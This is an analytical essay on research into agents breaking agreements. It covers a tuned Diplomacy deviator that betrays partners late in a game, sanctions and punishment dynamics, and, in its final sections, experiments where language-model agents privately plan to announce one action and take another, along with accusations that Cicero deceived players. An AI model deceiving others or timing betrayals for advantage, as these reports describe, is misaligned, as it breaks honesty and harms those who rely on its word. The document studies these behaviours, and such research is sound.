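| **Average length of games with a breach** | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| **Contracts kept, over all games** | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| **Share of games with a breach that the deviator won** | 53.1% | 52.6% |

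On average, the agent broke agreements more than four fifths of the way through the game, typically with seventeen to nineteen turns left. This was earlier than the last-round betrayal that backward induction predicts. The victims had time to respond, but the agent had waited until their response was unlikely to matter much.

The threat of punishment explains why the tuned agent broke deals so rarely. The researchers tuned it only to win, and their search could have settled on constant deal-breaking. If they had run the same search against Baseline Negotiators, it would very probably have produced an agent that broke deals all the time.

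### Whether the advantage is real

If every game has one winner, the deviator won about 14.49% of its games and each Sanctioning Agent won about 14.25%. The 1.7% difference is relative, and the absolute gap is only about 0.24 percentage points. Under Propose-Choose, the deviator won about 14.41% and each Sanctioning Agent about 14.27%.

Over 40,000 games, a player with an equal share would expect 5,714 wins. Chance alone makes that number vary, with a standard deviation of

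√(40,000 × 1/7 × 6/7) ≈ 70 wins.

The deviator's advantage amounts to about 83 extra wins under Mutual Proposal and 49 under Propose-Choose. The first is only slightly larger than one standard deviation and the second is smaller. Converted into the ratio that Kramár and colleagues report, the standard error is about 1.4%, so a 95% interval extends about 2.8% either way:

| | Reported advantage | Approximate 95% interval |
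|---|---|---|
| **Mutual Proposal** | 1.7% | −1.1% to 4.5% |
| **Propose-Choose** | 1.0% | −1.8% to 3.8% |

Both intervals include zero. Such an interval would exclude zero only after about 110,000 games if the advantage were 1.7%, and about 310,000 if it were 1.0%.

This estimate is approximate. The researchers played somewhat more than 40,000 games per cell, and if they gave the deviator each of the seven powers equally often, the true error would be slightly smaller. Their figure shows a 95% interval for every cell, using the colours of two small circles to indicate roughly where its ends lie. A reader cannot easily use these colours to check an advantage as small as 1%.

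The reported figures overstate the advantage because they come from the best cell in each grid, and the best of several noisy results is usually partly lucky. Some thresholds are so strict that the deviator almost never breaks a deal, so it plays just as the Sanctioning Agents do and its true advantage is almost zero. If five such cells had independent errors of 1.4%, the best of them would show an advantage of about 1.7% on average. Testing the chosen thresholds in a fresh set of games would remove this bias.

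More games would also not reduce the uncertainty that comes from training. Anthony and colleagues note that the intervals for their own win rates reflect only chance within games, and leave out the differences that would arise if they trained the agents again. The same is true here, because the policy and value function stay fixed.

Kramár and colleagues conclude that sanctioning "is not an ironclad defense", because the tuned deviator gains a slight advantage. That may well be right, but the results are also consistent with a deviator that gains nothing by breaking deals. More importantly, they rule out a large advantage for this kind of deviator. When nobody punished it, a Conditional Deviator could win two or three times as often as its opponents, but here even the best thresholds left the deviator about level with everyone else.

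### What a breach was worth

The 53% win rate in games with a breach, nearly four times an equal share, is weaker evidence that betrayal helps a player win than it appears. The agent breaks a deal only when the gain is large and its partners are weak or already fighting it for the win. A player in such a position has a good chance of winning whether or not it keeps its word.

The right comparison is with what would have happened in the same games if the agent had gone on keeping its contracts. Nobody played those games, but the overall results limit what the answer could be. An agent that never breaks a deal wins one game in seven against six Sanctioning Agents, because all seven play alike. Any advantage above that must come from the games with a breach:

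overall gain in win rate = share of games with a breach × average gain in those games.

Under Mutual Proposal, the overall gain is about 0.21 percentage points, assuming the reported advantage is accurate. The share of games with a breach is harder to determine because Kramár and colleagues describe these games only as "few", but the share of kept contracts gives a rough estimate.

Suppose the agent signed 100 contracts in an average game. If it kept 99.8% of them, it broke an average of 0.2 per game. It can betray each of its six opponents only once, so it can break at most six contracts in a game. It must therefore have broken contracts in at least one game in thirty and at most one in five. If it did so in one game in five, this raised its win rate in those games by about 1 percentage point, and it would have won 52% of them by keeping its word. If it did so in one game in thirty, the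 gain was about 6 points, and it would have won 47%.

These figures depend on the invented number of contracts and on an advantage that may be partly noise. If the true advantage were 4.5%, the top of the interval, the gain could reach 16 points, but the agent would still have won about 37% of these games without breaking a deal. On any of these assumptions, most of the 53% comes from the strong position the agent already had.

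### How a decisive betrayal hides in an average

An agent that keeps 99.8% of its contracts breaks one in 500. With 100 contracts per game, it could break a contract in as many as one game in five. The percentage is high because the agent signs so many contracts and because every contract counts equally. A peace between distant powers that could not profitably attack each other counts as much as a contract whose breach decides the game.

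Most of these contracts were also easy to keep, because the agent signs only deals that look better than no deal if both sides comply, and on a typical turn it would gain little or nothing by breaking one. How often it kept contracts when φ was large would be a better measure of its reliability. By design, it kept those only while its partners were still strong enough to make a breach dangerous.

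A Sanctioning Agent trusts every player completely until that player breaks a contract with it, so it is no more trusting after eighty kept contracts than after one. Keeping its contracts protects the Learned Deviator from punishment, but does not earn it extra trust that would make the final betrayal easier.

### How much the agent learned

The name "Learned Deviator" suggests an agent that discovered betrayal for itself. In fact, learning and programming contributed to different parts of it:

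| Part of the agent | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| **Judging positions and proposing moves** | Networks trained on human games and then by self-play, without contracts |
| **Negotiating** | An algorithm the researchers wrote |
| **Comparing a breach with compliance** | A rule the researchers wrote |
| **Watching the gain and the partners' strength** | Two measures the researchers chose |
| **How large a gain and how weak a threat** | Two thresholds tuned by grid search |

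The networks never made a contract during training, so their training included no examples of breaking one or being punished for it. The researchers then froze the networks and tuned only the last row. This did not change how the agent evaluates a position or what kinds of betrayal it considers.

Even so, the search could have produced a different agent. A low threshold for the gain and a high one for the threat would have led to early and frequent betrayal, and very strict thresholds would have led to none. The search settled on rare, late breaches, which is a finding about what works against Sanctioning Agents, although the sampling error makes it hard to tell whether rare breaches beat complete honesty. But the researchers decided in advance that the agent should look for large gains and weak opposition. The search could not have found, for example, that it is better to betray a strong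 partner before it becomes stronger, because the rule cannot express that strategy.

The networks may have learned partly from human games when attacking a neighbour works. For the imitation stage of training, Anthony and colleagues drew equally on games with and without messages. They left out the moves of any player who finished with fewer than seven supply centres, so the networks imitated people who had done fairly well. Some of those players had presumably attacked allies at a good moment. The networks were trained only on the moves, not on the promises these attacks broke, and later training by self-play may have changed what they learned.

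The experiment therefore shows that an agent can profit from using general playing skill, learned without any agreements, to decide when to break agreements. It did not test whether an agent rewarded only for winning would develop this strategy without a programmed rule.

### People who wait to betray

Kramár and colleagues find it "striking" that their agent resembles human players, who sometimes keep their promises until one crucial betrayal late in the game. As evidence about people, they cite *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (Niculae, Kumar and colleagues, 2015), a study of 249 online games in which players exchanged about 145,000 messages.

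Niculae and colleagues used the orders to identify friendships, counting two players as friends if they repeatedly supported each other's units. They counted a betrayal when one player ended an established friendship with a hostile act and further hostility followed. A friendship that had lasted two seasons had a 35% probability of ending. Pairs who had helped each other for ten seasons or more had a 23% probability of betrayal.

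Long friendships were therefore safer than short ones, although nearly a quarter of them still ended in betrayal. This may be because unreliable friendships tend to end early, rather than because long cooperation makes people more loyal. The figures are also based on the age of a friendship. Niculae and colleagues do not report how late in a game betrayals usually come, so their study offers only limited support for the comparison with the Learned Deviator.

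They mainly studied whether players' messages reveal a coming betrayal. Players about to betray a friend wrote more positively than players in lasting friendships, and they talked less about future plans than their victims did. These signs were weak. A classifier that used them identified friendships that would end in betrayal with 57% accuracy, where chance was 52%. The Learned Deviator gives no such sign, because it makes exactly the same offers as an honest agent until the turn when it breaks a contract.

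*It Takes Two to Lie* (Peskov, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) provides more direct evidence of what players intended. The researchers had people play twelve games online and label each message they sent as truthful or deceptive before the recipient saw it. Of 17,289 messages, fewer than 5% were lies, even though the researchers paid a $10 bonus to the most successful liar. Like the Learned Deviator, these players were honest most of the time and saved deception for when they thought it would help. But the percentages are not directly comparable, because a message may contain no promise, and a player can make a promise sincerely and break it later.

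In one of these games, the player running Italy lied from the first year. In 1906 Italy lied to England before breaking with it. By 1907 Italy was so strong that the remaining players allied against it, and Italy told each of them privately that it would accept a draw. They believed it, but Italy attacked and eliminated Austria. Italy told more lies that year than in any other. It did not win outright and shared the prize with the other surviving players.

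In another game, Russia broke two promises in a row, the other players took its apologies for more lies, and it soon lost. Games usually go this way for a Conditional Deviator facing Sanctioning Agents. These two games are only anecdotes, but they show that people can punish an early betrayal severely and still fall for a later one.

Peskov and colleagues also write that players often break an alliance once it stops being useful, to exploit a former ally's vulnerability. That is close to what ψ measures. They suggest that stronger players may feel freer to lie. In *It Takes Two to Lie*, a lie-detection model did better when it was given the difference in supply centres between sender and recipient. This is consistent with the idea that power affects deception, although better prediction alone does not show that the stronger player lies more.

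### A general incentive or a feature of Diplomacy

People and programs might converge on late betrayal because it is a good strategy wherever agreements are not binding. The logic behind the two thresholds also applies outside the game. An agent that cares only about its own success should break an agreement when the gain outweighs the harm from the retaliation that follows, and it should wait if a better opportunity is likely. If so, Diplomacy is a convenient place to observe an incentive that any capable, goal-seeking agent would face.

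Kramár and colleagues offer a narrower explanation. Diplomacy's designer made a game in which betrayal can benefit the betrayer when the victim would struggle to respond, so successful players of any kind will tend to discover this.

In Susan and Roberto's repeated prisoner's dilemma, no round is better than another for breaking a promise. As long as the chance of another round stays the same, a threat of permanent punishment that deters Susan in the first round deters her just as well in the hundredth, so a deviator tuned to that game would never break a promise.

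The narrower explanation therefore fits the evidence better, but the result could also apply outside Diplomacy. The incentive arises when the gain from a breach varies over time and the victim's power to respond can fade, and many relationships outside games have both features. For example, a firm about to leave a market has less to fear from the partners it lets down. The experiment cannot show how strong the incentive would be in such cases, because it covers only one game and its estimate of the gain is too small to distinguish from zero. A more informative test would tune the same kind of deviator in two versions of a game, where a breach weakens the victim in only the first. If the victim's fading power to retaliate is the cause, the agent should break its agreements late in the first version and keep them throughout the second.

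## How far the result on sanctions holds

Sanctioning Agents are programmed never to break a contract and never to stop punishing. Kramár and colleagues also considered what would happen if such agents could change, and found that a population of them is only at a "near-equilibrium", meaning that a player can gain by changing its own behaviour, but only slightly. An agent seems to gain by becoming a Learned Deviator, which won at most 1.7% more often than the Sanctioning Agents around it. A gain that small can still matter if agents keep learning, because many small improvements can gradually change how a whole population plays.

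### Two ways the defence can unravel

Sanctioning Agents might start breaking contracts themselves, since a well-timed breach may bring a slight advantage. They might also stop punishing, since punishing lowers their own chance of winning. Kramár and colleagues examined both possibilities. Bachrach and Kramár write that such problems "can gradually erode cooperation".

Each problem could make the other worse. Being ready to punish doesn't harm an agent's own results while everyone keeps their contracts. Once some agents break contracts, punishing them does harm the victims' results, and Kramár and colleagues note that this harm grows as more agents deviate. Agents that stop punishing avoid the harm, but they make it safer for others to break contracts.

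### Who pays for punishment

Suppose England has broken contracts with both France and Germany. Either victim can punish England by giving up 0.02 of its own chance of winning, which lowers England's by 0.10. The other five players then gain the 0.12 that these two lose. In this invented example, England starts with a 0.30 chance and France and Germany with 0.15 each, the five players share the gain equally, and the effects of two punishments add up. France's chance of winning is then:

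| | Germany punishes | Germany does not punish |
|---|---|---|
| **France punishes** | 0.154 | 0.130 |
| **France does not punish** | 0.174 | 0.150 |

The decision to punish a broken promise is a prisoner's dilemma too. France and Germany are each better off not punishing, whatever the other does, yet both are better off if both punish than if neither does. The four players England never betrayed do best. If France and Germany both punish, each of the four gains 0.048 without losing anything.

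Theorists call this the second-order free-rider problem. An ordinary free rider benefits from other people's cooperation without cooperating, while a second-order free rider cooperates but leaves the punishing to others. Henrich and Boyd (2001) cite a 1992 result by Boyd and Richerson that if a punisher privately gains more than they lose by punishing, punishment may become more common at first but cannot exceed a modest frequency. Henrich and Boyd explain that punishers provide a public good, which cooperators who don't punish can exploit. According to *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, these cooperators then displace the punishers, until so few punishers remain that ordinary free riders can return.

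People nevertheless punish at their own expense. In *Altruistic punishment in humans* (Fehr and Gächter, 2002), groups of people played six rounds of a game in which members contribute to a common pool, then six more in which they could also pay to punish each other. The groups changed between rounds, so a punisher never met the same player again and could not benefit if that player reformed. Contributions fell over the rounds without punishment but rose quickly once players could punish. Fehr and Gächter attribute the punishment mainly to negative emotions towards defectors. Anger led these players to punish without expecting anything in return, much as the fixed scoring rule does for Sanctioning Agents.

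How much the punisher loses also matters. In the experiments in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, punishment became established over successive generations of participants when it cost 1 cent, but not when it cost 5. A Sanctioning Agent is much less sensitive to the loss from punishing, because it accepts any loss smaller than the one it inflicts.

### Why a repeated prisoner's dilemma is more stable

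Kramár and colleagues contrast their result with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which can have a fully stable cooperative equilibrium. The main difference is how much punishing harms the punisher. If Roberto plays GRIM and expects Susan to keep breaking her promises, his best reply is to break his own, so she has good reason to believe his threat. A Sanctioning Agent's threat is credible only because the agent cannot abandon it. An agent that aimed only to win would often drop the threat once it had to carry it out.

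*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states a general theorem about threats like Roberto's. If all the players prefer some outcome to an equilibrium of a game played once, they can sustain that outcome when the game is repeated and another round is likely enough. They do so by threatening to go back to the original equilibrium if anyone breaks the arrangement. The result is a subgame perfect equilibrium, which means that every player would still find it worthwhile to carry out the threat when the time came, because nobody has to make a sacrifice to do so.

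The theorem does not apply to the seven Diplomacy players as a group, because no outcome raises all of their chances of winning.

The theorem also allows bad equilibria. If all players expect the others to defect in every round, defecting is still the best reply. Even a cooperative equilibrium can weaken unnoticed. When everyone keeps their promises, a player who would never punish does just as well as a GRIM player. Non-punishers could therefore become common by chance, and players would then gain by cheating.

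### Agents that learn what to punish

Other researchers at DeepMind studied agents that learn to punish through experience. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) put agents in a foraging game where some berries are poisonous. The poison takes effect only later, so the agents struggle to learn which berries caused the harm. They did better when eating the poisonous berries was taboo, meaning that other agents punished it.

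In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) added a taboo on a harmless berry to an existing one. With this pointless rule, agents learned faster and more reliably to punish violations and to obey both taboos. A likely reason is that more taboos gave them more practice. The improvement appeared in the middle stages of learning. The paper presented this kind of learning as a way to model how social norms form, but the researchers had decided in advance what counted as a violation.

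Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, let the agents learn this as well. In one of their two games, agents can replant berry patches in red, green or blue, and the more patches a colour occupies, the faster it grows. The group does best if it settles on one colour, but half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and half get twice as much from green. All of them also prefer eating to planting. In the other game, agents must clean up pollution and agree on which of two kinds to remove.

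Agents can punish each other with a short-range beam. One hit freezes the target for 25 time steps. A second hit before the effect of the first has worn off removes the target for another 25 steps and deducts 10 points from its score. Each agent's colour shows what work it did most recently, so others can easily spot a free rider.

The agents also share a public record of every punishment and every occasion when an agent could have punished another but did not. Each agent uses this record to train a classifier, a neural network that predicts whether the group would punish what the agent currently sees. The agent receives an extra internal reward for punishing when the classifier predicts that the group would punish, and an internal penalty for punishing when it predicts that the group would not. In the main experiments, the penalty was twice as large as the reward.

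Groups of these agents earned more in both games than agents without the classifier and its rewards, even after subtracting the harm that punishment caused. In the berry game, the most common colour took up more than half the patches on average. The agents mainly changed what they punished, rather than punishing less. Hits stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the pollution game. Agents without the classifier could also use the beam, so the ability to punish was not enough by itself.

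Shared punishment can stabilise a poor rule as well as a good one. Some groups, for example, settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred. When agents happened to plant blue early on and punish those who did not, the classifiers learned this pattern and the internal rewards reinforced it.

Vinitsky and colleagues also varied the design in the pollution game. When each agent learned only from punishments it had seen itself, groups still did better than those without classifiers, but not as well as those with the public record. The researchers normally stopped training the classifiers after a fixed time. When they let it continue, group earnings rose sharply at first and then fell. They suggest that the classifiers may have learned from stray punishments of cooperative agents, or lost the ability to recognise an offence once it had become rare.

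These agents learned which behaviour to punish, but the researchers gave them a reason to punish at all by rewarding them for punishing in line with the group. As with the Sanctioning Agents, the designers built in a motive to punish despite the disadvantage to the punisher. Neither experiment shows that agents rewarded only for their own success would accept that disadvantage.

### Repetition, reputation and enforcement

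Kramár and colleagues suggest several additions that might keep learning agents cooperative. The same agents could play many games together, or track each other's reputations. An outside authority could also provide remedies for broken contracts, as courts do.

Tewolde and colleagues compared similar mechanisms using six language-model agents, built on models from 2024 and 2025. They told each agent to maximise its own points in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. In the repeated games, the agents had an 80% chance of another round and could see what had happened in the last three. The researchers tested five arrangements against a one-off game:

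- **Repetition:** the same agents play each other again and again.
- **Reputation with a short record:** agents change partners every round and see their new partner's past games.
- **Reputation with a full record:** they also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved, and so on further back.
- **Mediation:** agents can let a neutral program choose their moves by rules they know in advance.
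- **Enforced contracts:** agents agree on payments that depend on what each of them does, and the software carries them out.

The scores below run from 0% if everybody defects to 100% if everybody cooperates. For the last column, the researchers simulated a population in which the more successful models gradually replace the others. They could not do this for the reputation systems.

| | Average over all match-ups | After selection |
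|---|---|---|
| **One-off game** | 7% | 2% |
| **Repetition** | 59% | 99% |
| **Reputation, short record** | 32% | – |
| **Reputation, full record** | 23% | – |
| **Mediation** | 70% | 100% |
| **Enforced contracts** | 80% | 100% |

In the simulation, selection reduced cooperation in the one-off game but increased it under repetition, mediation and enforced contracts. This is encouraging, because Kramár and colleagues feared that learning would make agents less cooperative. But the simulation included only six existing agents, none tuned to find the best moment to defect. The payoffs were also the same in every round of a repeated game, so an agent could not wait until its partner was too weak to retaliate.

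Reputation did surprisingly little to encourage cooperation. The agents defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round, but they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. Agents therefore gained little from a good reputation. They also cooperated less when they had the full record, although in theory it should help, because it can show whether a player defected out of greed or to punish a cheat.

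Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, obtained the opposite result with a system called RepuNet. They tested groups of 20 agents, all using the language model GPT-4o mini, in the prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving programme and an investment game. In the investment game, a trustee proposes how to divide the proceeds, and the investor decides whether to accept. If the investor accepts, the money doubles, and the trustee can then divide it as agreed or break the agreement.

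With RepuNet, agents describe and rate each other after every encounter, pass on gossip, and decide whom to deal with again. They also assess their own reputations. Ren and colleagues removed parts of the system to see which of them mattered. Averaged over the last five rounds of five runs, the cooperation rates were:

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full system** | 93% | 85% | 98% |
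| **No gossip** | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| **Gossip but no reputations** | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| **Neither** | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Gossip added little, and ratings mattered far more because agents used them to choose partners. Cooperative agents formed clusters and cut off those with poor reputations. About 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving programme was positive, so it was not mainly a way to warn others about cheats.

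Partner choice probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. In the reputation games run by Tewolde and colleagues, agents had to play whichever partner they drew, so they could punish a bad reputation only by defecting, which gave them a bad record too. Agents using RepuNet could choose other partners instead. RepuNet's prompts also asked agents to think about their own reputations, which may have encouraged them to cooperate. Diplomacy lies somewhere between the two, because a player can refuse contracts with a treacherous neighbour but cannot choose a different neighbour.

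Agents also need to know how to act on information about trustworthiness. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five language-model agents negotiate a series of projects, with one of them secretly trying to prevent agreement. A deal needed four of the five votes, so the saboteur could not block it alone. After each negotiation, the agents updated their trust scores for one another and carried only these scores into the next. They identified the saboteur within a few negotiations, but the scores alone did not significantly increase the rate of agreement. When the researchers also told the agents how to use the scores, the rate rose by up to 23 percentage points. The DeepMind agents did not have this problem, because a fixed rule determined how they responded to each breach.

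### How the design affects the Diplomacy result

Sanctions look more effective here than they often would be elsewhere, because the victim learns of every breach at once and never accuses an honest partner. If breaches could be hidden or disputed, some deviators would escape punishment and mistaken accusations would start needless feuds. But punishment is also weaker here than it could be, because only the victim reacts. If every player responded to a breach, a deviator could face six hostile players after betraying one.

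One-turn contracts probably favour honesty too. A player that wants to attack next turn can decline to renew the peace and then attack without breaking any promise. It loses the advantage of surprise, but it avoids punishment. If France and Germany agreed to ten turns of peace, either might have to pass up several good chances to attack in order to keep its word. But longer contracts could also strengthen sanctions, because a player that broke one would lose a more valuable relationship. The experiment does not show which effect would be larger.

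All the agents use the same neural networks, so a deviator can predict its victims' moves unusually well, and a Sanctioning Agent can accurately judge which moves will hurt the deviator most. Agents trained in different ways would make more mistakes at both tasks, so it is hard to say whether sharing networks favours sanctions overall.

The networks and behavioural rules were frozen during the experiment, so Sanctioning Agents could not learn that punishment was reducing their wins and respond by punishing less. Conditional Deviators also could not learn to wait for a better moment to break an agreement. The Learned Deviator partly corrects for this, but Kramár and colleagues tuned it against opponents that did not adapt. Sanctions may be less durable than the main results suggest when both sides can adapt.

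Starting every game afresh works against sanctions. A player that breaks a deal just before winning escapes punishment entirely, because its victims do not remember the breach in the next game. Suppose instead that a breach raises a player's chance of winning by *g*, and that in every later game the others refuse to deal with it, which lowers its chance by *d* each time. If the probability of another game is always *w*, its expected later loss is

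*dw* + *dw*² + ... = *dw*/(1 − *w*),

which is larger than the gain when *w* is above *g*/(*g* + *d*).

Earlier results give rough values for *g* and *d*. If the Learned Deviator's measured advantage was real, its average gain in games with a breach was roughly 1 to 6 percentage points under Mutual Proposal. A player that nobody will deal with should do about as badly as the lone silent agent among six negotiators, whose win rate was 4.6 points below an equal share. With these values, the threat of being shunned would outweigh the smallest gain if the chance of another game were above 18%, and the largest if it were above 57%. Repeated play could therefore remove the incentive for a late betrayal even if rematches were far from certain.

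Shunning a deal-breaker across games might also avoid the problem of who bears the burden of punishing it. The six negotiators in those games each won slightly more than an equal share, so as a group the other players would gain by excluding a known deal-breaker. But any one of them could have reason to deal with the outcast, because the agents sign only contracts from which both sides expect to gain. The other players would also have to recognise the deal-breaker in later games, which would be difficult if agents could change their names.

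Honest players are also at a disadvantage because no outside authority enforces agreements. If software blocked forbidden moves, nobody could break a contract, so nobody would need to punish breaches. A large enough fine would also deter breaches, without the victim having to give anything up. An authority could even compensate the victim, for example by returning a captured supply centre. Sanctioning Agents can make England less likely to win after it takes Paris, but France gets the city back only by retaking it.

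## Whether agents that use language keep their promises

Kramár and colleagues wrote the rule that made their deviators break contracts. Nobody writes such a rule for a large language model, a neural network trained to produce text, first on a vast amount of human writing and then further by its developer. If a language model breaks an agreement to gain something, that behaviour comes from its training and its instructions. In the main experiments on this question, researchers told the models to maximise their own payoff, so the experiments test whether a model with that goal treats its promises as limits on how it may pursue the goal.

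### Promises at the Diplomacy board

Meta's Cicero negotiated with people in ordinary English. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) write in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* that they controlled its messages to be "largely honest and helpful" to the players it spoke to. Cicero first chose the orders it meant to give that turn, and a language model then wrote a message to fit them. But it recomputed its plan whenever it sent or received a message, so it could make a promise that matched its plan and break it after the plan changed. Cicero gave the conversation only a little weight when it chose its final orders. A move lost only about 0.014 in estimated value if people were a hundred times less likely to make it than another move after the same conversation. A Conditional Deviator applies no such penalty when it compares its options.

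Park, Goldstein and colleagues accused Cicero of premeditated deception in a 2024 survey of AI deception. A broken promise alone does not prove this, because Cicero may have planned the breach when it made the promise or changed its plan afterwards. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues used a program to compare promised moves with actual orders in 24 games Cicero played with people. The program flagged broken commitments in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people and in 1.5% of people's messages to each other. Only about half of the flagged cases in a test sample were real, so these rates are rough, but they are no evidence that Cicero was less reliable than the people it played. Players still suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people.

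Cicero was a specialised program with a planning system for Diplomacy, but *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) describes a way for general-purpose language models to play the full game. Over eight games per model, two copies of GPT-4o judged which promises the model playing France had made and whether it kept them. The models most often broke promises of support or of a joint attack. Kimi-K2 broke the largest share of its promises and Gemini-2.5-Flash the smallest. That gap may partly reflect what they promised, since Kimi-K2 made twice as many promises to attack as the other models, while Gemini favoured promises of neutrality. A player can keep a promise of neutrality by accident, as with a peace contract, but has to give a specific order to keep a promise of support.

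### Announcements that the researchers assigned

In Diplomacy it is hard to tell how much a player gains from a breach. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead used six small games with known payoffs in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*. They told a model the rules, what it had publicly announced it would do and what the other players had announced. The model then chose its action in private. It played each game once, in a group of three to five, and the other players existed only as announcements in the prompt.

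In one of the games, Weakest Link, each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and receives three times the lowest effort in the group, minus twice their own. Suppose a model announces an effort of 5 and the lowest effort announced by anyone else is 2. If everyone keeps their word, the model gets 3 × 2 − 2 × 5 = −4. If it lowers its effort to 2, it gets 3 × 2 − 2 × 2 = 2, and the others lose nothing because the lowest effort is still 2. Shi and colleagues call this a win-win deviation.

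In another game, Public Goods, each player has five tokens and can put any number of them into a pool. The pool grows by half and the players share it equally. In a group of three, a player gets back half a token for each one it contributes. A model that announces five and contributes nothing makes a selfish deviation, because it gains 2.5 tokens while each of the other two players loses 2.5.

The models departed from 56.6% of their announcements on average:

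| Model | Announcements broken |
|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 68.2% |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 66.7% |
| **GPT-5** | 63.9% |
| **Llama-3.3-70B** | 58.9% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 56.6% |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 56.6% |
| **GPT-5-nano** | 55.5% |
| **DeepSeek-v3.2** | 54.0% |
| **Qwen3-30B** | 29.4% |

These rates depend heavily on which announcements the researchers assigned. They tried every possible announcement equally often, including foolish ones. An agent that ignored its own announcement would still match it by chance half of the time in the three games with two actions, and one time in six in the three games with six actions. On average, it would break 66.7% of its announcements, the same rate as GPT-5-mini. The average model's rate was only ten percentage points lower, so most models seem to have given their own announcements little weight, with Qwen3-30B the clear exception.

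The models did use what the other players had announced. In Weakest Link, essentially all of GPT-5-mini's departures would have raised its payoff if the others had kept their word. A Conditional Deviator chooses in the same way. Shi and colleagues' measure of temptation is the same as φ, the gain from the best breach when everyone else complies.

The models were also more willing to break an announcement when nobody else would be worse off. They made a win-win deviation in 72.9% of the cases that allowed one, and a selfish deviation in 38.4% of the cases that allowed one. The overall figure of 56.6% therefore includes many deviations that other players would have had little reason to mind.

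Shi and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5.1, read the reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements and score how far it acknowledged the breach. For most models, most of the reasoning either did not mention the announcement or mentioned it without acknowledging the breach. They conclude that the usual failure is unreflective pursuit of payoff, not deliberate deception. This evidence is limited because the prompt asked only for "brief reasoning", and a model may take account of something it does not write down.

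### Whether an assigned announcement is a promise

These models did not break an agreement by the standard of the Diplomacy experiments. They had not agreed to anything, no partner gave up anything in return, and no real player relied on the announcement.

Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same temptations. They argue that a model that departs from an assigned announcement would probably depart from its own as well. But a model that chooses its own announcement can announce what it already plans to do. If it is instead assigned an announcement of effort 5 when 2 is the sensible choice, it must either follow a bad plan or contradict a statement it didn't make.

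The experiment is still useful evidence of how much a commitment on record affects what models do. The model was told in the prompt that it had made the announcement, and was given no reason to think otherwise. An AI agent working for a company may also inherit commitments from an employee or another program, and a customer who relies on one loses just as much if it is broken, whoever made it. The experiment is much weaker evidence of whether models would make promises they do not intend to keep.

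### Announcements that the models made themselves

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a second experiment by many of the same researchers, tested this directly. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, and then chose its action after seeing everyone's announcements. After each round, the agents saw all the actions and payoffs and rated how much they trusted each of the others. They were shown their own ratings again before the next round.

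The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude-Opus-4.6. When all five agents used the same model, the share of broken announcements varied enormously between games:

| Model | A game with a low rate | A game with a high rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude-Opus-4.6** | 0.0% (Weakest Link) | 61.9% (Volunteer's Dilemma) |
| **GPT-5.2** | 15.3% (Weakest Link) | 96.7% (Diner's Dilemma) |
| **Llama-4-Maverick** | 10.2% (Tragedy of the Commons) | 98.6% (El Farol Bar) |

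The paper's summary attributes the range from 0% to 98.6% to a single model, but the lowest figure is Claude's and the highest is Llama's. Even so, each model's rate changed so much from game to game that it makes little sense to call any of them honest or dishonest in general. Letting models choose their announcements did not consistently raise or lower the rate compared with the first experiment.

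In the games with the highest breach rates, over 90% of the broken announcements followed a private plan to announce one action and take another. The earlier finding that models rarely mention their announcements is consistent with this, because that experiment had no planning stage. The planning prompt may also have encouraged such plans, since it asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where someone must accept a loss or everyone suffers a larger one, only 4.5% of GPT-5.2's breaches followed such a plan. It seems to have changed its decision after hearing from the other agents.

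### Breaking one's word and still cooperating

In the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split the bill equally and each orders a cheap or an expensive dish. Each diner gets a payoff of 3 if all of them order cheap dishes and 2 if all of them order expensive ones. If only one orders an expensive dish, that diner gets 6.8 and the others get 1.8 each. Ordering the expensive dish is always better for the individual, so the game is a five-player prisoner's dilemma.

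Groups of five Llama agents and groups of five GPT-5.2 agents broke their announcements about equally often, but in opposite directions. The last row shows groups that mixed Claude and GPT-5.2, from the fourth round on:

| Group | Usual announcement | Usual order | Announcements broken | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Five Llama agents** | Expensive | Cheap | 98.4% | 2.99 |
| **Five GPT-5.2 agents** | Cheap | Expensive | 96.7% | 2.00 |
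| **Claude and GPT-5.2 together** | Expensive | Expensive | About 0% | 2.00 |

The Llama agents announced that they would behave selfishly but then cooperated, and they earned almost as much as a group can. Their false announcements harmed nobody and were still informative, because an announcement that is nearly always the reverse of the truth predicts the action as well as an honest one does. The GPT-5.2 agents broke promises in the usual sense, by promising to cooperate and then not doing so.

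Claude and GPT-5.2 agents in mixed groups also began by announcing the cheap option and ordering the expensive one. Within a few rounds they were announcing the expensive option and ordering it. Their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 on a five-point scale, but their payoffs never changed. The agents had become honest about refusing to cooperate, so they would rank far above the Llama agents on promise-keeping alone, even though the Llama agents earned more.

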